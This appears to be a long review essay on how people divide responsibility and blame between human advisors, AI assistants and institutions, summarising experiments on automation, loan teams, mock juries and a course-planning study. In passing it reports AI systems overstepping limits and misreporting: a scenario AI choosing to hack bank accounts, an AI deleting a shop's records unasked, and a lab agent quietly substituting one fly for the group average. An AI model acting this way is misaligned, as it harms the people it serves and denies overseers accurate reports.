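In the same experiments, participants also answered one question about other people, rating whether a human "remains responsible for the classification process" when using the system. In the first experiment the average rating was 5.9 with the less accurate system. With the accurate system it was 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard one. Douer and Meyer put these ratings and participants' ratings of their own felt responsibility on a common scale and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, had instead described the earlier study as showing that people attribute more responsibility to others.

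The raw ratings for other people were higher, but only the question about other people used the word "responsible". Students may have thought that a person remains responsible for a job even when a machine does most of it. The common scale removes this difference in level, so the comparison mainly shows that both kinds of rating fell when the system was better.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a more direct comparison, with 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, one student, the actor, did the hard version of the task with both alert systems while the other sat behind and watched. The actor's measured share was 81% with the less accurate system and 49% with the accurate one, while the predicted shares were 69% and 12%. Both students then rated the actor's contribution by answering nearly the same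 three questions as before.

Actors' ratings of their own responsibility fell from 4.5 with the less accurate system to 2.5 with the accurate one, while observers' ratings of them fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. In a rough conversion from the seven-point scale to a 0 to 100 scale, these are drops of 33 and 18 points, compared with a 32-point drop in the measured share. So observers noticed that the better system left less for the person to do, but they did not lower their ratings enough.

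An advisor's client is also an observer, but usually knows less than these observers, who watched 200 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. Douer and Meyer suggest that a more distant observer, such as a manager, might be even more biased, which would mean assigning the human too much responsibility when the machine is good.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer found some signs of this at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic cleaning cycle. If the sensor is wrong, the detergent ruins a full tank of milk. But 99.975% of the alerts are correct, and even when the operator believes the tank still has milk in it, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Given the costs of a spoiled tank and an unnecessary inspection, the best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's calculated responsibility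 is 0.

Five employees judged a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and 2,000 litres of milk were lost. One of them, a control-room operator, assigned him little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. In another case, where the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, the supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the operator only partly responsible.

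Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. They also call the answers anecdotal, which is fair with five respondents. The supervisor may not have made an error, though. In the first case he had filled the tank himself half an hour earlier, and he explained that the operator could have called him. He was faulting the operator for not checking, and that complaint can be valid even if the operator's causal share was 0. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* similarly reports that people blame drivers for crashes they could not reasonably avoid.

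### One overruled warning

The basic ResQu measure averages over many decisions, so it can't show how responsible an advisor was for one particular plan. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore proposed two measures for single past events. Their opening example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether ignoring a warning that proves correct always justifies a resignation.

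The first measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one from the machine's output, one from the person's own observations, and one from both. The person's share is larger when the combined estimate is closer to the person's own. The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was given the combined estimate, and the best available action always scores 1.

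In one worked example, a system raises an alarm that on its own implies a 72% chance of a real problem, while the person's own observation implies a 1% chance. Combining the two properly gives 8%. The person rejects the alarm, but the problem turns out to be real. The person's share of the information is 79%, yet the decision to reject scores 1 for reasonableness, even though missing a real problem is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm.

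An advisor might overrule a correct flag because he has just read the rule in a rule book that contains a misprint. His refusal scores 1 for the invalid plan under the pivotality model, but he scores 0.08 under Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, given an 8% chance that the flag was right. An advisor who overrules a correct warning can therefore receive almost any amount of blame, depending on the measure. To judge his blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the student would need to know what he had read and how reliable the assistant was, and she probably knows neither.

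### Changing habits and duties

The basic ResQu measure also assumes that behaviour is stable. If the advisor checks everything in September but by December approves whatever the assistant lets through, an average over the term describes neither month. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times, or calculating it only once behaviour has settled. They also acknowledge that the model does not account for time pressure, which could matter a lot to an advisor with another student waiting.

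A more basic problem is that the formula omits the advisor's duties. He gets a 0 whether he follows the assistant because the university told him to or because he doesn't bother to check the rule book, though the student might reasonably judge these cases very differently.

Douer and Meyer offer their measures as an additional tool for people who design systems, investigate accidents or make legal and ethical judgements. A court could use them to avoid overstating how much an operator influenced an outcome, and still find that the operator had a duty to check.

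## The view that responsibility stays with the human advisor

An advisor who follows the assistant on every plan has a causal share of 0 under ResQu, but many people would still hold him responsible for the plans. One explanation is that they look for someone who had discretion and a professional duty to use it well. In an advising session, only the advisor fits that description. The assistant may do most of the checking, but the advisor could have rejected its recommendations, and the university can reprimand him if he gets a plan wrong.

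This view can be a descriptive claim that people leave responsibility with the human advisor, or a normative claim that they are right to. Evidence for the descriptive claim doesn't establish the normative one, because people could consistently blame advisors who don't deserve it.

### Loan officers with an AI teammate

The most direct evidence for the descriptive version comes from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, about team mistakes where nobody can tell which member was at fault. They predicted that people would hold a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. One might instead expect an employee to blame an AI teammate, because people often distrust AI and tend to protect themselves from blame.

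Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people blame someone less if orders or a narrow job left that person little choice. Their example is Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which mechanics got less blame than the executives who had pressured them. An AI works within instructions and limits that people set, so observers may see it, like the mechanics, as having had little choice. The human teammate would then look like the one who could have questioned the result.

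In each experiment, participants read about a two-member team, either a person and an AI or two people, that assessed loan applications at a bank. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, scored from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the person being judged). That person was sometimes the participant ("you") and sometimes an employee in the story.

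| Study | Participants | Human in question | Mistake | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate | Shift | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 (both scenarios) | Employee | Falsified client records | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | | Employee | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
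| 3 | 296 | Participant | Loans that clients couldn't afford | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 (both perspectives) | Employee | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the shift divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. (For the falsified records, the paper gives a shift of 13.2 points in one place and 14.2 in another. The effect size fits the smaller figure.)

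The shift appeared in all six comparisons and was about as large for a filing error as for falsified records. When participants judged themselves, they also took more of the blame with an AI teammate than with a human one, though not always more than they gave the AI. In the first study, they still held the AI slightly more responsible than themselves, with an average score of 47.8. In the fourth study, participants rated themselves 8 to 10 points less responsible than the employee, whether the teammate was an AI or a human.

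Participants disagreed more than the averages show. In the falsified-records scenario, most people split responsibility roughly evenly between two employees, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. Answers were much more spread out for an employee and an AI, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points, and some participants probably held the AI mainly responsible.

### Freedom to decide

In the second study, participants also rated which teammate had more autonomy, such as the freedom to plan the work or make decisions without consulting anyone. On a similar slider, they gave the employee about 53 out of 100 when the teammate was another employee and about 70 when it was an AI.

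Nyilasy and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Having an AI teammate raised the employee's perceived autonomy by 17.6 points, and each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility. The product, 5.3 points, is a little under half of the study's total shift of 12.15 points, so the other 6.8 points must come from something else.

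They also tested two rival explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they take responsibility for mistakes to compensate. But in the third study, participants felt no significantly greater threat from an AI than from a colleague, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The other was mind perception, or how far people think an AI can tell right from wrong, understand feelings and make plans. In the fourth study, participants rated the AI 3.6 out of 7 on these abilities and human teammates between 4.6 and 5.0, but the ratings did not significantly predict how they assigned responsibility. This suggests that people could see an assistant as very clever and still put most of the blame on the advisor, as long as they think the assistant has little freedom to choose.

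The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Participants rated the employee's autonomy just after assigning responsibility, so someone who had called him responsible may have described him as freer in order to be consistent. Nyilasy and colleagues also measured autonomy only in the second study and mind perception only in the fourth, so they never tested the two explanations against each other.

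Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, provide some support from a different kind of case. Their participants read about a human and an AI involved in hacking bank accounts, and rated the blame for each on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could have given both the maximum. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants gave the human 87 in either role, but gave the AI 57 for ordering the hack and 47 for carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado think people may see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

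The same explanation also limits the view. Participants blamed the AI more than the user when the user had only asked it to make money and the AI itself chose hacking. Nyilasy and colleagues similarly suggest that their effect could reverse if an AI had broad authority or if procedures restricted the human's choices. An assistant that follows every session unprompted might seem to have more freedom than the one at the bank, although fixed degree rules are also a fairly obvious constraint.

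### A teammate is not an overseer

The loan experiments have several limits. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Participants imagined a situation at a bank and had nothing to lose by accepting blame. The AI also assessed applications jointly with the human, whereas the student's assistant checks a plan the advisor has drafted.

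Unlike a teammate, an overseer has the visible job of catching mistakes. On the role view, this could shift blame towards the AI or the university. But the advisor wrote the plan, so there is less doubt about where the error started than at the bank. The loan experiments are therefore most relevant when the advisor and the AI both miss an error, because it may be unclear who should have noticed it. They provide little evidence about caught errors, which are the subject of the course-planning experiment.

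Participants in the first study judged only who was more responsible. The other studies averaged answers to three questions: whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. The last question favours blaming the human, since it is hard to see how anyone could punish software. Participants were never asked who should have known about the mistake or checked for it, so any conclusion about epistemic responsibility is an inference.

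### When the advisor deserves it

Nyilasy and colleagues think participants had no good reason to blame either teammate, so the right answer would have been an even split. This is debatable, because two employees who approve loans together both have a duty to get them right, but if one of them is an AI, arguably only the human has that duty. A participant who moved the slider towards the human may therefore have been reasoning sensibly.

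But being the only candidate doesn't make someone responsible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose three conditions that a person must meet to be morally responsible for something:

- **Causal power:** the person is able to make a relevant difference to it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what could be done.
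- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through.

Sterz and colleagues wrote about people who oversee AI systems, whereas here the AI checks the person. But their definition of responsibility covers any agent, so it can apply to the advisor. They add a fourth condition for effective oversight, fitting intentions. Responsibility doesn't require it, so an advisor who could easily have looked up the course but didn't care remains responsible. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of specialists from several disciplines, repeats the same four conditions. Several of Sterz's co-authors took part in the seminar, so the report isn't independent support.

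An ordinary advisor meets all three conditions for responsibility. He can change the plan, he has the rule book and the training to use it, and he decides what to send. An AI flag that names the relevant rule makes it easier for him to find out whether the plan breaks it. If he overrules the flag without checking, he has less excuse than an advisor working alone. The AI's involvement can therefore be a reason to hold him more responsible.

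He can also fail to meet each condition. He lacks causal power if the university's system registers the schedule before he confirms it or despite his objections. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". He may lack epistemic access if the assistant flags a course without a reason and he has thirty seconds to respond. Automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own search for information, can have a similar effect, because he has little reason to keep looking when the assistant has been right for months. Exhaustion, or a job too monotonous for anyone to stay attentive, can weaken his self-control.

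Taken literally, the knowledge condition would excuse an advisor who never read the rules, so it has to cover what he should have known. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame can do this. Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge is enough, because that depends on the context.

Their account also lets several parties be responsible for the same thing. If the university knew that the assistant was using last year's rules, the university also had the power and the knowledge to prevent the error. People may be open to holding more distant humans responsible too. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the hacking story, participants assigned a large causal role to the developer and a smaller one to the user, at least when the user had only asked the AI to make money. They hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

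How responsible people feel also depends on whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose how to handle ten emergencies. An AI ruled out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. So an advisor who can only confirm may not feel very responsible, even though the student sees him approve the plan.

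### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to leaving responsibility with the human is that people may do so for convenience. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the human protects the technology's good reputation by taking the blame, despite having had only limited control over what happened.

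One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

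Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes that contributed to the accidents. She also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since holding a machine accountable doesn't serve justice in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed and managed the system.

Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that people are more likely to blame the nearest human when an accident is recent and there was a visible sign of trouble. An advisor who overruled a flag from the AI would fit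 this description fairly well.

Elish studied news coverage and official reports on a few well-known accidents. These cases are good evidence that people can blame an operator who had little control, but they can't show how often this happens. The experiments on shared-control driving are more useful for that question, and Nguyen and colleagues describe mixed findings.

More recent work applies the idea to people who supervise AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, focuses on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Passi and Singh argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to do the job. For example, users can't use a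 pause button well unless they know what the agent has done and when to stop it.

They describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user who wanted to check the answer properly would have had to read all of them. At a biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, an agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly's movements instead, and the result happened to fall within the accepted range. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

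These examples show how hard oversight can be, but they don't show anyone unfairly taking the blame, which Passi and Singh present as a risk. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. An advisor needs much the same if the university expects him to judge the assistant's flags and notice what it misses.

Suppose a university cuts advising appointments to ten minutes because the assistant now checks every plan, but nobody updates the assistant's rules. One advisor, with a queue of students waiting, lets an invalid course through. Another has a free afternoon and the current rule book, but lets the same course through because the assistant didn't flag it. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the university bears much of the responsibility in the first case, while the second advisor has little excuse. Both students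 receive the same plan, confirmed by an advisor who could apparently have changed it, so they may well blame their advisors equally.

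## The view that people also hold the AI responsible

A student who blames her advisor may blame the assistant too. Even in the loan experiments, participants assigned the AI teammate between 35 and 52 of the 100 points of responsibility. Some researchers think people treat an AI as something that can be at fault. If so, people could assign an AI overseer some of the blame for a bad plan, and might blame the advisor less than if he had worked alone.

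### Mock jurors who blame the software

The mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues provides an estimate of how many people do this. Each participant judged two of four accidents:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a scammer used a recording of a cloned voice to extort money from a family.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
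- **Leaked manuscript:** an AI system reproduced parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded.
- **Data loss:** an AI system deleted a shop's records while fixing a neighbour's website.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault covering carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In a second phase, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, then divided the fault again among the other three. In a third phase, they saw how the law would turn their percentages into money. Seeing this rarely moved anyone across a legal threshold.

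In the first phase, most participants never blamed the AI, but 36% assigned it some fault in at least one of their two cases, even after training in what legal fault requires. Of all individual judgements, 25% assigned some fault to the AI.

The rate was 40% for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. In the last two cases, nothing showed that the AI had contributed to the harm. The diet plan also included a warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first, which the victim ignored. This resembles a case where an AI's flag is overruled, and it suggests that people seldom blame an AI for a danger it pointed out. But the diet itself was safe and the fasting did the damage, so the AI might have escaped blame even without the warning.

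One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the records "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, but added that it could only do what the deployer's settings allowed. Participants who credited the AI systems they used every day with more ability to plan or feel were barely more likely to assign fault to the AI. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero.

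### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. They report that this happened in either 27% or 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. Both figures come from essentially the same answers and differ in what counts as movement. Three jurors show how this works. In the leaked-manuscript case, all three began by giving the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. After the AI dropped out, they answered as follows:

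| Juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. If that share belongs with the company, juror B moved 8 points to the victim and the user, and juror C moved 25. By this standard, fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 judgements (73%).

But juror B may not have changed his mind about anyone. Without the AI, only 85 points remain, and scaling them up to 100 turns the victim's 10 into 10/85, or about 12%. The same calculation gives the company 47% and the user 41%, which is exactly juror B's answer. If only departures from these proportions count, juror C moved fault and juror B did not. By this standard, fault moved in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. (Two judgements drop out because they had given the AI all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale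 up.)

The two figures measure different things, so they are not the ends of a margin of error. The higher one assumes that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee or a defective product. Nguyen and colleagues discuss legal arguments for this without fully committing to it. The lower figure is more informative about psychology because it counts only people who changed how they ranked or weighted the remaining parties. Even this figure may be too high, since some jurors may simply have reconsidered, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still included.

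In the student's case, the university would be the deployer and the advisor roughly the AI's user. Someone who first blames the assistant and then learns that it can't be at fault might therefore shift the blame to the advisor instead of the university. An onlooker might even blame the student for picking the course, though the student seems less likely to blame herself.

### How much the AI decided

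People's willingness to blame an AI also depends on what it decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado varied this in their story about hacked bank accounts. In one version the user ordered the hack, and in another he asked only for money. In a third he only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI decided by itself to acquire money and to steal it. They then swapped the roles in the first two versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

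| Instruction | Given by | Blame for giving it | Hacking done by | Blame for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human | 87 | AI | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI | 57 | Human | 87 |
| Make money quickly | Human | 50 | AI | 74 |
| Make money quickly | AI | 26 | Human | 94 |

In the third version, where the AI received no instruction, participants rated its blame at 73 and the user's at 49. The AI's blame rose sharply once it chose the harmful method, and also having its own goal made no further difference. Ratings of how much each party caused the losses followed the same pattern. Participants also thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm when it had chosen the method (69 out of 100) than when it had followed an order (52), although it carried out the same hack in both cases.

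In every role in the story, people gave the human 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI that did the same thing. This fits the earlier explanation that people see an AI as less free to choose. But they still gave the AI some blame, even when it had only made a vague request.

These results don't show that blaming an AI reduces the blame people give the human. The user's blame fell from 87 for ordering a robbery to 50 for asking for money when the AI chose the method, but asking for money is also a much smaller offence. A later experiment is more suggestive. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked for money then got only 28, even though the separate scales let people blame the AI more without blaming the user less.

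In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Stuart and Kneer tested the trade-off more directly, in an experiment on reckless behaviour with 347 participants. The more sophisticated the AI was, the more blame participants shifted from its user to the AI. An advisor might therefore receive less blame if the AI overseeing him seems sophisticated, at least if the student thinks of him as the AI's user.

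### Robots, companies and supervisors

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared an AI with other parties that did the same thing. They had 513 Americans read about a new fertiliser that could pollute the local groundwater. Depending on the version, the user was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the risk or didn't. People either became ill or escaped harm because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

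Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever did it. Blame depended most on whether the employee, company or robot had known about the risk. The robot got somewhat less blame than the others in most versions, and the gap was clearest when people became ill.

Surprisingly, participants also blamed the robot less when it caused harm than when, by luck, it caused none. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. The evidence is fairly thin, since the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew the risk and not significant when it didn't. They favour the explanation that actual harm makes people look for a human who is truly responsible. If they are right, a student might fault the assistant for a harmless slip, but look for a person to blame if the slip means she has to pay for an extra semester.

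That person might be whoever supervises the AI. Kneer and Loi, in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, found that people held human agents more responsible than AI agents, but blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. A university that replaces a human checker with software might then get more of the blame for a missed error, even if the software gets less than the human checker would have. The finding is harder to apply to the advisor. He supervises the assistant in the sense that he can reject its flags, but it also checks him.

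### Can an AI deserve blame?

Many philosophers would say that the participants in these experiments were making a mistake. When people blame a traffic jam for making them late, they mean only that it caused the delay. Holding someone blameworthy is different. On the several accounts that Stuart and Kneer review, it may mean judging that the person showed ill will, resenting them, or trying to make them feel sorry. None of these seems to make sense for software. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, likewise argues that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, but accepts that a system which analyses and evaluates the data for a decision can look like the responsible authority. An AI overseer could easily give that impression.

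The usual defence of these experiments is that they describe what people do. In the preprint of their fertiliser study, Stuart and Kneer accept that people's willingness to blame machines doesn't settle whether machines deserve blame. They argue that blaming machines would still matter if it became widespread, because public opinion often decides who counts as blameworthy, and designers need to know how people will react.

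This reply is enough to defend the view as a claim about psychology, but it leaves open what participants meant by "blame". Some may have blamed the robot only in the way they would blame a traffic jam. Stuart and Kneer have some evidence against this. They let participants downgrade their answers, for example by agreeing that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution instead of knowing about it. Participants were no more inclined to do this for the robot than for the employee. But the downgrade option concerned knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out a looser sense of "blame".

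The objection may also be weaker for epistemic responsibility than for moral blame. *Should Care Robots Answer?* separates answerability from accountability and considers how far care robots could be answerable. An assistant that cites the degree rule behind its flag gives a reason that someone can examine, so it can answer for the flag in that limited sense, even though nobody could sensibly punish it for being wrong.

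### From an AI that acts to one that only checks

In most of these stories, the AI does the damage itself by hacking a bank, deleting files or polluting the groundwater, whereas the student's assistant can only warn or stay silent. The driving experiments in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) are closer to the student's case. A driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. An AI assistant, if switched on, advises the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but the driver stays in control. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a scale from -100 to 100.

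A follow-up experiment used a warning device without AI and included only the crash. The table shows how ratings changed when each system was on instead of off.

| Warning system | Outcome | Change for the driver | Change for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Crash | -28 | +47 |
| AI | No crash | -43 | +137 |
| Not AI | Crash | -17 | -14 |

Participants held the AI partly responsible for a crash even though it only gave advice, but they rated it 68 points below the driver. They assigned no responsibility to the ordinary device, yet they described both systems as tools. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants also held the AI far more responsible for a safe outcome than for a crash.

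The evidence that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. Longin and colleagues report no effect of the ordinary device, but their confidence interval for the driver's 17-point drop runs from about 6 to 29 points. The ordinary device may therefore also reduce the driver's responsibility slightly. They also tested the two kinds of system in separate experiments, with 746 and 194 participants.

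The experiment is a reasonable guide to how people assign responsibility when an assistant gives a warning and things still go wrong. It doesn't cover cases where both the driver and the assistant miss the problem, because the silent assistant was switched off, so nobody could have expected it to warn the driver.

Other findings differ on whether people would blame an assistant for staying silent. In the fertiliser study, blame depended heavily on knowing about the risk, which suggests little blame for an assistant that misses an invalid course, since it doesn't know about it. But Stuart and Kneer describe earlier experiments on moral dilemmas in which participants blamed artificial agents more than humans for failing to act. Those agents faced a choice and knew what was at stake, so they are only loosely comparable to an assistant that notices nothing.

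How much people blame the AI may also depend on why it missed the error. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager in which people blamed robots more for failures that seemed to come from a lack of effort than from a lack of ability. An assistant that had the right rule but failed to check the course might then get more blame than one with outdated rules, though the student would need someone to tell her which had happened.

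The university's name for the check could also affect whom students blame. If Longin and colleagues' result carries over, a student might assign some blame to an "AI assistant" but none to a "degree-rule validator" that runs the same check.

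## Whether an AI that catches an error earns credit for it

When the assistant flags an invalid course in the student's plan and the advisor replaces it, the role and influence views both predict that the student will give the assistant some credit for the valid plan. The human-centred view predicts that she will give it much less credit.

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by a group at Colorado State University, one on course planning and one on a medical scan. Participants rated how much they trusted the expert, the AI and the two together. They weren't asked whom they credited with the correction, so "credit" here means extra trust.

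### The course-planning experiment

Kim and colleagues recruited 157 people online, who each played a student named Alex Morgan. Alex logs in to a mock university portal to plan next year's courses and chats with an advisor named Sophia Nguyen. Sophia lists the mandatory classes (personal finance, social studies and ethics) and suggests some electives. The participant ticks three electives from a list, says whether Alex prefers mornings or afternoons, and clicks through the rest of the session. In the automatic version, the participant reads on the portal that an AI system will assist Sophia without her having to start it.

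Each participant saw one of six sessions. Sophia either got the schedule right straight away or overlooked an invalid course, and she worked without AI, with an advisor-invoked check or with an automatic one. When she made a mistake without AI, she corrected it herself. In the other two error sessions, the AI identified the invalid course. When she made no mistake, the automatic check kept confirming her choices. Every session ended with a valid schedule, so differences in the ratings can't be due to the quality of the final plan.

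Participants then answered four sets of questions:

- Sixteen questions, adapted from a standard questionnaire on trust in experts, covered Sophia's expertise, integrity and benevolence.
- Three statements covered whether Sophia was trustworthy, whether it felt good to rely on her and whether her information could be trusted. Participants who had seen an AI rated the same statements for the AI and for the advisor-AI team.
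- One question asked how trustworthy Sophia was on a scale from 1 to 100.
- One question asked how likely they would be to use her again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

### The advisor lost trust and the AI gained none

Participants trusted Sophia less when she made a mistake, even though someone always corrected it. Without AI, her average score for general trust was 84.6 out of 100 when she made no mistake and 63.9 when she made one. Mistakes also clearly lowered her perceived expertise, F(1,151) = 21.89. (F compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, and would usually be near 1 if mistakes made no difference.) They accounted for roughly an eighth of the variation in the expertise ratings. Participants were also less willing to use her again.

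Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between people who had watched it catch an invalid course and people who had only watched it approve valid ones.

After a mistake, participants rated the advisor-AI team significantly lower on two of the three statements. This is a little surprising, because a team that catches its own mistake has arguably shown that its safeguards work. Some of the damage to Sophia's reputation seems to have spread to the team.

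The type of check made no significant difference to any of the ratings. The experiment therefore didn't support Kim and colleagues' prediction that a visible AI check would shift trust towards the AI or the team. They conclude that trust stayed anchored to the advisor.

### Whether the AI softened the penalty

The averages do show a pattern. Sophia's mistake cost her most when she worked alone and least when the AI was monitoring automatically.

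| Check | Reuse, no mistake | Reuse, mistake | Drop | General trust, no mistake | General trust, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 | 84.6 | 63.9 |
| Advisor-invoked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 | 83.3 | 67.3 |
| Automatic | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 | 82.2 | 72.6 |

(The 82.2 is worked out from averages in a follow-up study by the same group.)

Kim and colleagues expected this order, but the interaction, which tests whether the drops differ by more than chance would explain, was not significant. In follow-up comparisons, the drop in reuse was significant without AI and with the advisor-invoked check, but not with the automatic one. These comparisons don't show that only automatic monitoring protects an advisor, because one drop can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different.

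This is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the drop without AI at 1.36 points larger than the drop with an automatic check, give or take about 1.2 points. That range barely excludes zero, and the comparison, between the largest drop and the smallest, was chosen after seeing the results. Even if the gap is real, about a third of it comes from the sessions without mistakes, where Sophia's rating was already lower with an automatic check (5.93) than without AI (6.36).

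The experiment was also too small to find moderate protection. Kim and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, but detecting a difference between two drops takes many more people than detecting a single drop. By the same rough calculation, the automatic check would have had to remove about 1.7 of the 1.97 points for the experiment to detect it reliably, so an AI that halved the penalty would probably have gone undetected.

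Sophia got her lowest reuse rating in the session where she corrected the mistake without AI, though the three ratings after a mistake did not differ significantly. This fits poorly with the influence view. If people gave credit for contributions, her rating should have fallen least in that session.

An earlier version of the paper, which reported on 77 participants, could not address this question. It had no session in which Sophia made a mistake without AI, so it had no measure of the penalty for an unaided mistake to compare with the other penalties.

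### What the Bayesian tests cover

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data fit better when the explanation left out the type of check, by a factor of 3.7 to 6.7 depending on the rating. They also fit better when it left out the interaction between type of check and mistakes, by a factor of 3.6 to 14.5. Researchers usually call a Bayes factor from 3 to 10 moderate evidence.

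But these tests used only the 109 participants who had seen an AI, since the others could not rate one. They therefore compare the advisor-invoked check with the automatic check. They are moderate evidence that the choice between the two matters little, but they don't show whether having an AI matters. The reuse pattern depends largely on the sessions without AI, which these tests leave out.

The published factors also don't cover the most relevant comparison, between an AI that caught a mistake and one that had nothing to catch. The only evidence for "no extra trust" is the lack of a significant difference. With 109 people, the experiment had at best about an even chance of detecting a real gain of half a point on the seven-point scale.

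### The same design with an ultrasound scan

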